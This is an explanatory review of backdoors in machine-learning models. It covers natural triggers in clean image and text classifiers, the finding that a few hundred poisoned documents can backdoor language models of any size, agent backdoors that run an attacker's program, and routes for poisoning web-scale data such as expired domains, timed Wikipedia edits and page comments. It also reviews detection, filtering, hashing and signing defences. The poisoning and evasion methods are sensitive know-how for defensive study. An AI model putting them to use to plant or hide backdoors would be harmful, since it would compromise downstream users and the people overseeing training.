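Models that honest developers trained on clean data can also contain small, effective trigger patterns, like those Neural Cleanse sometimes finds for unattacked labels. Researchers call these patterns natural backdoors, and they work because the model learned a shortcut during training. A scanner may therefore report an attack that never happened, and an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor without poisoning anything.

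### How a shortcut becomes a trigger

Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training photographs of cows show grass, but only 50 of 1,000 photographs of camels do. A model that labels every photograph with grass "cow" and every other photograph "camel" classifies 95% of them correctly. As with a planted backdoor, clean accuracy does not reveal the shortcut. Anyone who notices the shortcut can make the model label a camel "cow" by photographing the camel on grass.

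A real network would probably use the animal's shape as well, which would make grass a less reliable trigger. Grass also fills much of the picture. A natural backdoor is a greater security concern if, like many planted triggers, it is small and works on nearly every input.

### Fifty-six downloaded models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for backdoor-like triggers in 56 models from public collections. Forty were image classifiers, half of them trained on ImageNet and half on CIFAR-10. Fourteen classified film reviews or news articles, and two analysed computer programs.

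Their definition does not mention an attacker. A model f has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and there is a single rule G for altering inputs such that

f(G(x)) = t for most inputs x, with Φ(h(G(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

G must also leave a person's judgement of the input unchanged. No program can measure that directly, so the second condition is used as a proxy. The function h describes the input, for example by its pixels or its overall style. The function Φ measures the distance between two descriptions, and β limits that distance. Tao, Wang and colleagues took β from published attacks, so a natural trigger counted only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same kind.

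They searched for counterparts to 11 planted attacks on image models. For each CIFAR-10 model, they tried five or six target labels and reported the highest success rate, so the averages below reflect only the most vulnerable label tried on each model.

| Kind of trigger | Average success on 20 CIFAR-10 models (%) |
|---|---|
| Half of an image from another class | 99.9 |
| Faint change to the whole image | 95.5 |
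| Change of style, such as sunrise light | 89.8 |
| Fixed patch | 88.3 |
| Blended pattern | 86.4 |
| Patch that varies in place and content | 83.6 |
| Simulated reflection | 79.7 |
| Faint stripes | 68.7 |
| Colour filter | 68.0 |
| Few pixels, in a shape that varies by image | 57.7 |
| Slight warping | 31.5 |

Some of these triggers were smaller than planted ones. In one ImageNet model, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, made the model assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the target class. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. For text, the researchers found triggers of at most ten words that succeeded more than 80% of the time in all 14 models. Adding the word "tomatoes" caused about 90% of favourable film reviews to be classified as unfavourable, perhaps because the word is associated with the review site Rotten Tomatoes.

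The first row of the table is weak evidence because a person might also hesitate over the label if half of the picture showed an aeroplane. The size limit allows such a large change only because the published attack made one as large. By contrast, Tao, Wang and colleagues conclude that warping has no natural counterpart.

They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. The best of three existing scanners found 65, and Neural Cleanse found 24, all of them patches. The older scanners were built for a narrower range of triggers, so a broader search is bound to find more, and their lower counts do not show that they are poor at finding planted backdoors.

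### Where the triggers come from

To find the cause, Tao, Wang and colleagues computed four triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once and tried them on five others. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, although one that changed the style of the image succeeded only about 50% of the time on some networks. Triggers computed on one family of architectures usually worked better within that family than outside it. Changing the training settings had less effect, and success generally stayed near or above 50%.

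They conclude that the dataset is the main cause. The transfer between networks supports this, but all eight networks learned from the same dataset, with none trained on different photographs of the same ten classes for comparison. The shared triggers could therefore also come from something else the networks have in common, such as the way image networks process small patterns.

If natural triggers arise from ordinary data, that would explain why defences against planted backdoors did so little to stop them. One defence, STRIP, overlays other pictures on a suspect image and flags it if the predicted label stays the same, because a planted trigger tends to determine the label whatever else is in the image. Against natural patches that worked on all classes, STRIP missed fewer than 20% of triggers for only 3 of 20 ImageNet models. Pruning neurons that are inactive on clean images also left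 natural patches working, presumably because these triggers use the same neurons as the normal task.

Retraining against the triggers worked better. Tao, Wang and colleagues generated new patches during training and taught a CIFAR-10 network to ignore them. Patch success fell from 95.0% to 26.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. But style changes still succeeded 73.3% of the time, and half-images always did. Training against style changes instead cut their success to 35.8%, but patches still worked on 82.1% of images. Hardening a model against one kind of trigger therefore does not reliably protect it from others.

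### Natural backdoors in robust models

Tao, Wang and colleagues also examined five ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained adversarially. The perturbation budget limited the overall size of a change, measured as in randomized smoothing. At small budgets, a detector that searches for patches consistently found valid triggers with more than 70% success. At a budget of 5.0, the only working patches exceeded the size limit for a valid trigger, but clean accuracy was only 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary network.

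A second detector, which searches for style changes, gave less consistent results. Its trigger succeeded only 20% of the time on the network with a budget of 1.0, but 60% of the time on the network with a budget of 3.0. A stronger defence against adversarial examples therefore did not always give better protection against natural backdoors. The 20% figure may understate that network's vulnerability, because the search may have missed a better trigger.

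### Clean models that detectors flagged

According to Tao, Wang and colleagues, *EX-RAY* (2021) had already reported that natural backdoors lead scanners to flag many clean models. The same problem arose in TrojAI, the US programme that Reese and colleagues describe, in which competing teams tested detectors on models without knowing which contained backdoors. Reese and colleagues prefer to call a natural backdoor a "natural vulnerability" because "trojan", their word for a backdoor, implies intent.

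The researchers first looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. These made up 4–14% of the clean models in nine of twelve rounds, but there were only one or two in each of the other three. They then compared the training settings of the misjudged models with those of 10,000 random selections of clean models.

In the fourth round, only the adversarial training budget stood out, and it tended to be larger in misjudged models. In the fifth, half of the misjudged models were trained on grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets. Neither pattern appeared in every round. The researchers tested each setting separately at a 5% threshold, so about one in twenty would stand out by chance. They also did not establish that the misjudged models had natural backdoors. The detectors may have performed poorly on an unfamiliar kind of clean model.

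Reese and colleagues ran a more direct test by searching for patches in models from the eleventh round, which recognised traffic signs in 256 × 256 pixel images. They optimised patches of three sizes, on the sign or in the background, five times for each model. Large patches usually worked on both clean and backdoored models. Small patches on the sign, covering 5–15% of its area like the planted triggers, succeeded more than 80% of the time only on some backdoored models.

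Many of those successful patches reproduced the planted backdoor. When the original class had a planted trigger, 73% of them sent images to the same wrong label as that trigger, and most looked similar to it. Once the researchers excluded patches that shared a label with a planted trigger, success rates were similar for clean and backdoored models, and apparently no small patch on a sign exceeded 80%. (Their sentence about this limit seems to be missing a "not", because as printed it contradicts the results for the reproduced triggers.) Planted triggers almost always worked. Black squares, random noise and unfamiliar signs generally did much worse than optimised patches, so covering part of the picture does not explain the effect.

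Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers were effectively a different class of attack, and that natural ones did not distort the programme's scores. This is less alarming than the 88.3% average for patches on CIFAR-10, but the two tests differ. TrojAI's staff had made their models resistant to adversarial examples, to separate adversarial examples from backdoors, and had planted triggers that were nearly perfect. A weaker planted trigger, or a clean model without that resistance, would be harder to classify.

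### Shortcuts in satellite images

Patches are only one kind of natural trigger. Reese and colleagues also describe a model that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. If a military base has a pitch, the model may call it a school, and an army that knows this could build one for the purpose. To look for such weaknesses, they compare the model's error rates on images of the same class y with and without some incidental attribute:

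S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p is the error rate on n images with the attribute, p′ is the rate on n′ images without it, and p* is the rate on both sets together. A score far from zero means chance is unlikely to explain the difference between p and p′.

They applied this to a vision transformer with 67% accuracy, trained on over a million satellite images in about 60 classes. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 for images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock and −15.5 for images from one group of map zones. A negative score means the model made fewer errors in that group.

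These scores show that errors depend on time and place, but they do not measure how useful the attributes would be to an attacker. The scores also depend on the number of images: error rates of 20% and 30% give a score of about −5 with 1,000 images in each group and about −16 with 10,000. The researchers also tried many time windows and map zones and kept the highest scores. To interpret the difference in error rates as a causal effect, they assume that the attributes are independent of each other and of the class. This is doubtful for location, since countries differ in what they build. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and leave it to later work to test whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

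### Language models

There is much less evidence about large language models. Reese and colleagues define a natural trojan as unintended harmful behaviour that arises from patterns or biases in untampered data, but the experiments in their chapter used only planted backdoors. These experiments measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it processes a new one.

In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, the trigger received a large share of attention on the one prompt they tested. They also compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two backdoored versions, using five prompts for each of two trigger words. Each word received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two. This could help an investigator who already suspects a particular word, but it does not show whether natural triggers attract attention in the same way. The 14 text models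 of the 2022 study do not provide that evidence either, because they only sorted text into two or four categories.

### Why a trigger can look like any other feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that it is fundamentally difficult to tell a planted trigger from a natural feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels correct. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. Hats already occur in ImageNet, so a cat in a hat is a plausible training image. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball" without any change to the training data. Earlier work they cite found a similar effect with deer antlers in CIFAR-10.

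A detector that looks only at the data therefore has no general basis for flagging the hats but not the antlers. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Other defences assume that poisoned images form a separate group inside the network, or that training on them does not help the model classify clean images. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

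They argue from these examples and from the lack of a precise description of natural images, but they do not prove that no detector can succeed. Some of their hats look pasted on, as they partly concede. Still, the argument holds if even one attacker has better editing software, and it applies directly to semantic backdoors, whose triggers already occur in ordinary scenes.

### Searching for the strongest feature

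Khaddaj and colleagues then propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on images with a certain feature when k other images with that feature are in its training set. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A red square that always comes with the label "dog" is a strong feature because a model can learn it from a few examples, while "sky" is weak because one more picture with sky in it changes little. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than every other feature that appears in equally many images. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no basis for singling out the planted one in a defence.

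Their method measures strength without knowing the feature in advance:

1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the dataset.
2. For each image z, estimate a weight for every training image, showing how much its presence changes the networks' performance on z.
3. Search for a group of images that help each other much more than the remaining images help them.
4. Repeat the search from many random starting points, remove the images that turn up most often, and train a new model on the rest.

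An exact search would take too long, so the third step repeatedly swaps images in and out of the group as long as this improves the result. The table gives accuracy on images with the trigger for five of their eight tests on CIFAR-10, so higher is better. Inverse self-paced learning is an earlier defence by Jin and colleagues.

| Attack | Poisoning rate (%) | No defence (%) | Inverse self-paced learning (%) | Strongest feature (%) |
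|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 1.5 | 19.9 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Dirty-label | 5 | 12.9 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Clean-label, altered images | 1.5 | 75.6 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| Clean-label, altered images | 5 | 41.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 10 | 52.1 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

The method worked in all eight tests, but the older defence did slightly better in six. The clearest advantage was against the last attack in the table. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.5 to 3 points, partly because Khaddaj and colleagues usually removed 10% of the dataset. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 removed images were clean.

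The assumption initially failed in the second test, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Even half the dataset contained so many triggers that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training each network on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by examining the poisoned images, which a real defender could not identify in advance.

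The method also needs the full training set, so it cannot test a finished model from an unknown source. It cannot show that an attack took place either, because every dataset has a strongest feature, and the procedure would delete a tenth of the images even from clean data.

### Cause or effect

A backdoor can be defined either as a trigger that an attacker planted or as any trigger that works. Tao, Wang and colleagues defend the second definition by comparison with ordinary software, where a flaw is a vulnerability whether a programmer introduced it deliberately or by mistake, because an intruder can use it either way.

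The argument for the first definition is strongest when the attacker keeps an exclusive advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone might exploit a natural adversarial example, while their backdoors require a secret key and can work with far smaller changes to the input. But a sticker used as a trigger needs no key, and anyone who sees it can copy it. The attacker's remaining advantage is knowing the trigger from the start, whereas others have to search for a natural backdoor, usually with access to the model or a similar one.

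Under the second definition, whether a model has a backdoor depends on the limits set for how large a trigger may be, how often it must succeed and which kinds of alteration count. All 56 models failed Tao, Wang and colleagues' test, so rejecting every model with a natural backdoor might leave a buyer with nothing to use. Measuring how vulnerable a model is gives more information than a yes or no. The definition also covers some universal perturbations, which most researchers class as adversarial examples.

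### Auditing a model with an unknown history

Suppose a company considers 1,000 downloaded models, of which attackers have tampered with 20. A scanner finds working triggers in 19 of the 20, and also in 98 of the 980 others. All 117 alarms are correct if the company wants to know which models an outsider could manipulate, but 98 of them are false if it wants to know which models somebody attacked.

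An auditor concerned with a trigger's effects can work from the model alone. They would search for several kinds of trigger, report each one's size and success rate, and compare these figures with those for other models that do the same task. Retraining may reduce the risk even if nobody knows where a trigger came from. The main weakness of this approach is that the search can miss a planted trigger that is large, rare or cryptographically hidden.

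An auditor who wants to know whether someone planted a trigger needs evidence from outside the model, such as the training data, the training records and the identity of the supplier. Testing the trigger on other models can also help. If it works on models that other people trained on independent data, it is probably natural. If it works only on the suspect model, tampering is more likely, although an unusual dataset or architecture could have the same result. The data must be independent because a poisoned public dataset could give all the models the same backdoor.

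A natural trigger can cause the same accident as a planted one, so a trigger's effect matters more than its cause when a company decides whether to deploy a model. The cause matters for what the company does next. If the supplier planted the trigger, it may have planted others that the search missed, and its other models are suspect too. A natural trigger isn't a reason to distrust the supplier in this way, but a new model trained on the same data may well have the same trigger.

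## How much poisoned data is needed and what data checks can catch

A large language model may learn from trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web, and no auditor can read them all. The risk of a backdoor depends on how much poisoned text an attacker needs, how easily that text can enter a training set, and which checks would stop it.

### A fixed number of documents

Earlier experiments on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption.

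They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, so larger models also received more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

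The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They regarded an increase of 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed amount with a fixed share of 0.1%.

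| Model size (weights) | Clean text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest and the largest model. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest. In Manoj and Blum's formula, the number of poisoned examples needed also does not depend on the number of clean ones, but it can grow with the model's complexity. Souly and colleagues saw no such growth over a roughly twentyfold range of model sizes.

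The experiments tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so the minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250 and might differ somewhat between model sizes. A large difference is unlikely, because during training the backdoor began to work in every model after a similar number of poisoned documents. The largest model tested was far smaller than the leading commercial models. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be about 0.000003% of the text, and nobody has published a test at that scale.

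### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

The number 250 applies to one very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed training from a published, partly trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

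In a related test, Souly and colleagues added the poison at three stages of pretraining, the last after four times as much clean text as the first. At every stage, the backdoor worked well after four fully poisoned batches. A batch is the group of examples used for one update of the weights. Each batch here held 1,024 examples, so the attack took about 4,100. That is far more than 250, although part of the difference comes from packing the poison so densely. They found that each poisoned example was more effective when the poison was spread over more batches, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

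The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where an attacker might work for a contractor that supplies training examples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time at every dataset size.

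They summarised the GPT-3.5 results in a formula for the success rate with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

success ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

For 80% success, the formula gives 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 37 when n is 100,000. Both are below the measured 50 to 90, perhaps because the printed constants are rounded, so the formula is useful only for the trend. It implies that an attacker needs about five more poisoned examples when the clean data grows a hundredfold. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a larger effect. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

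Souly and colleagues did not test complicated behaviours, such as writing subtly insecure code, and they left open whether these require more poison.

### Whether the backdoor is permanent

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives further training, and the backdoors they did test became weaker with it. The evidence therefore does not support press claims that this kind of backdoor is permanent.

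Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened Pythia's language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. The model also soon stopped responding to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident. In Llama, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero.

Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and longer training nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, so a developer would need to know what the attacker wanted in order to design it.

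Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which a backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived ordinary safety training, but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

### Newer experiments

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a direct repeat of the main experiment, which held the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. It is also an open theoretical question whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) mentions a scaling law by Subramanyam and colleagues that depends on the poisoned fraction. But scaling laws usually predict a model's average performance, and poison may affect that differently from how it affects the model's response to a single rare trigger.

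Two papers from 2026 add evidence on what survives later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The attacker poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, and all later training was clean. The backdoor made the agent run a program the attacker chose. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was text that occurs naturally on the target's computers, such as a company's name in a file path. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

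| Model size (weights) | Natural text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Counting the best of 32 attempts is appropriate for an attacker who can keep trying, but it may overstate the backdoor's reliability. A 92.7% success rate over 32 attempts is compatible with a single-attempt rate as low as 8%. The poisoned models behaved normally on clean prompts and scored about as well as unpoisoned ones. The backdoor was also hard to see right after pretraining. It emerged only when clean fine-tuning taught the model the conversation format, so testing only the pretrained model could have missed it.

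All three models learned from the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment does not test whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters. At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.0005%, the largest model still sometimes ran the attacker's program. That rate is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. This result suggests that a small amount of text can plant a behaviour more dangerous than gibberish, but succeeding sometimes is a much lower standard than producing gibberish reliably.

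Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend with model size. They poisoned pretraining text to make models favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The trend may differ because this poisoning had no trigger. Ordinary training text often mentions well-known companies and can correct a bias about them, but it almost never contains an attacker's trigger.

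### How much of the web an attacker could change

In these experiments, researchers add the poison to the training set themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could do so. They examined ten image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, with a caption or a name for each image. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and supply different images at the old addresses.

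Carlini and colleagues looked for expired domains in 2022 and calculated what share of each of ten datasets an attacker could control for $1,000. The table shows six of these datasets, and the figures in its last column are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains (%) | Available for $1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51 | 0.10 |
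| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51 | 0.61 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48 | 0.32 |

The paper elsewhere gives a slightly higher range of 0.02% to 0.79% for the ten datasets. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but even COYO-700M had images on expired domains the day it was released, because its developers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

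An attack on an old list of image links matters only if people still download the images. To test this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, returned an error message to every request, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They then tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. They left the captions unchanged because someone who buys a domain cannot edit them. The trained model mislabeled a chosen image in 60% of cases. In a second test, the poison made a safety filter reject a chosen harmless image more than 90% of the time. Neither attack used a trigger, so both are data poisoning without a backdoor.

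Volunteers usually undo malicious edits to Wikipedia quickly, but developers train models on copies of the site that Wikipedia makes twice a month at predictable times. A malicious edit made just before a copy can stay in the training data even if a volunteer removes it from the site an hour later. Carlini and colleagues used past editing records to estimate that an attacker could have got changes into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected editing limits and account bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

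The researchers reported the problems before publication, and six of the ten datasets then added hashes of the original images. The researchers also added an optional hash check, which users have to turn on, to the most popular download program. Wikipedia's operators acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report a change to their schedule. Three similar datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

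### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a modern open training set, and most of the rest comes from general web pages. Graf and colleagues estimated how often an attacker's comments on such pages would reach a training set. They inserted the comments into saved copies of pages, rather than posting them on live websites, and ran the copies through the same steps that developers use to prepare data.

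Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages. In 71.9% of those cases, the comment was still there after a program had extracted the text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that a random page carries the attacker's comment into the training set is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but they counted every page with a comment section as open to the attacker. In practice, moderators and login requirements would block some posts.

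The comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much text as 250 of the documents used by Souly and colleagues. Nobody has shown that so little text is enough for a backdoor.

Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters only slightly more often than pages with poisoned ones, at 7.2%, so the filters were not detecting the poison. Some developers later use a language model to rewrite the training text. This step removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the false claims that the attacker wanted models to learn. Advertisements were a poor way to insert poison because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers save.

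### Demonstrations and real cases

Poisoning has been feasible for years, but there is very little public evidence that anyone has used it to plant a backdoor in a real attack. Most cases reported in the press are demonstrations. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), an automated news summary, the researcher Katie Paxton-Fear showed in July 2026 that ten malicious training examples and less than $100 were enough to backdoor an open model so that it ran an attacker's code. A machine-written summary is weak evidence for the details, but the result is plausible given the small numbers in other fine-tuning experiments. It shows that an attacker could backdoor a model that others might download, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done so.

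Some people also publish false claims online in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. This can be an attack that affects users, but it is not a backdoor, because the claim appears whenever anyone asks about the subject, without a secret trigger. It may not be data poisoning either, since many chatbots search the web while answering and can repeat a page that was never in their training data. An investigator would have to turn off web search to tell whether the claim came from the training data.

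As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of investigators finding a trigger in a deployed model and tracing it to an attacker. Such a case would be the strongest evidence. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison data. In Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images, they found one domain that had a new owner and returned different pictures, but the pictures were advertisements. They found nothing that looked malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M.

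That search used one method and covered data up to 2022, and victims of a successful backdoor may never notice it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence of how many hidden cases exist.

### Records, hashes and signatures

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and security agencies from the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, joint advice on protecting training data. It recommends three related checks.

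A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. The agencies recommend a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite. If investigators find poisoned data from one supplier after an incident, the developer can use the record to look up everything else from that supplier and every model trained on its data. A developer cannot use the record to determine whether a web page is trustworthy.

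If LAION-400M had included a hash of each image as collected, users could have rejected any picture that a new domain owner had substituted. Hashes help only if users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six popular download programs that Carlini and colleagues examined for each dataset, only one could verify them.

Hash checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly, for example because a website resized them. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images, almost all of which were probably harmless. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the data, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

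A digital signature also identifies who approved the data. The agencies advise developers to sign the original dataset, have each person sign their changes, and stop a training run if the database fails its check.

Like the integrity attestation that Vassilev and colleagues suggest, a valid signature shows only that the data have not changed since somebody signed them, so it can't detect poison that was already there. If a page contains an attacker's comment when a crawler saves it, or a copy of Wikipedia contains a malicious edit, the signature covers that too. Malicious edits therefore need to be caught before the copy is signed. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold back each copy while trusted editors review recent changes. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

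General web pages have no trusted original to check a hash against, and no editors whose corrections a data collector could wait for. NSA and its partners describe filtering at this scale as a best-effort task and say they cannot prescribe precise methods. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it for now. They also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised material, but this cannot cover poison the supplier hasn't discovered.

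Two other parts of the advice fit backdoors poorly. The agencies suggest adding clean data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. But in experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later, 250 poisoned documents still worked with more than twenty times as much clean text. Training on clean data after the poisoned data did weaken some backdoors, so the order of the data may matter more than the amount. The agencies also say that a sudden change in a model's performance is more likely to indicate an attack than a slow one. That may help detect attacks that lower accuracy, but not backdoors.

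### Filtering the data

A filter is meant to remove poisoned examples from the training data. The simplest kind flags outliers, which are examples that differ statistically from the rest. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues turned into random tokens, which made them obvious outliers, so a developer could probably have removed most of them. The documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues were harder to spot because they were ordinary technical prose.

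A fixed number of documents makes an imperfect filter more valuable than it may seem. Suppose an attacker needs 250 documents in the final training set and a filter removes a share c of the poisoned ones. The attacker then has to submit

250 / (1 − c)

documents. A filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. Unlike the scanners that test finished models, such a filter can also afford many false alarms. If it wrongly removed 1% of 260 million clean documents, the developer would lose 2.6 million of them, which would hardly affect the model. The losses may fall unevenly, however. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning by Birhane and colleagues that careless filters tend to erase the experiences of marginalised groups.

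The calculation assumes that the filter catches a constant share of the poisoned documents. But many developers publish their filters, and an attacker who can run the same filter can keep rewriting a document until it passes.

A second kind of filter measures influence, which is how much one training example z affects the model's answer to an input x:

influence of z on x = ℓ(f₋z(x), y) − ℓ(f(x), y)

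Here f is the model trained on all the data, f₋z is the same model trained without z, y is the answer in question, and ℓ is the loss. If removing z makes the loss much larger, z helped the model learn that answer. Retraining a language model once for every document is impractical, so researchers estimate the difference instead. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks to make their estimates.

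Even an exact influence calculation could miss the poison, because adding or removing one document barely changes the model when many others carry the same trigger, as in one of Khaddaj and colleagues' tests. The filter therefore has to consider groups of similar documents. It also needs an input x on which the model misbehaves, which is hard to find before an incident because the developer does not know the trigger. Influence is thus better suited to tracing a known backdoor to its source than to finding an unknown one.

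Attackers may also leave the trigger out of the data. Souly and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model a secret response to certain prompts without including either the prompts or the response in the training text, so a search for suspicious phrases would find nothing.

Data checks can also rely on agreement between sources. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image caption only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This would also discard accurate information that only one site has published. Combining several models, as NSA and its partners suggest, could also help if each model learns from a separate part of the data, as in partition voting. With 100 parts, each model would receive two or three of 250 poisoned documents, probably too few for a backdoor, but each would also have less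 data to learn from, which makes the method unattractive for large language models.

### Which check covers which channel

These checks all examine data, but an attacker can also install a backdoor through the other channels. The table compares the checks above across four channels, and adds verified training, in which the trainer proves that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data.

| Installation channel | Provenance records | Hashes and signatures | Filtering | Verified training |
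|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | Partly: show the source, not whether it is honest | Partly: catch changes after collection | Partly: catches unusual or repetitive poison | No |
| Fine-tuning data | Partly: show who supplied each example | Partly: catch changes after signing | Partly: people can also read small datasets | No |
| Training process | No, unless they also cover the training run | No | No | Yes, if the proof includes the random numbers |
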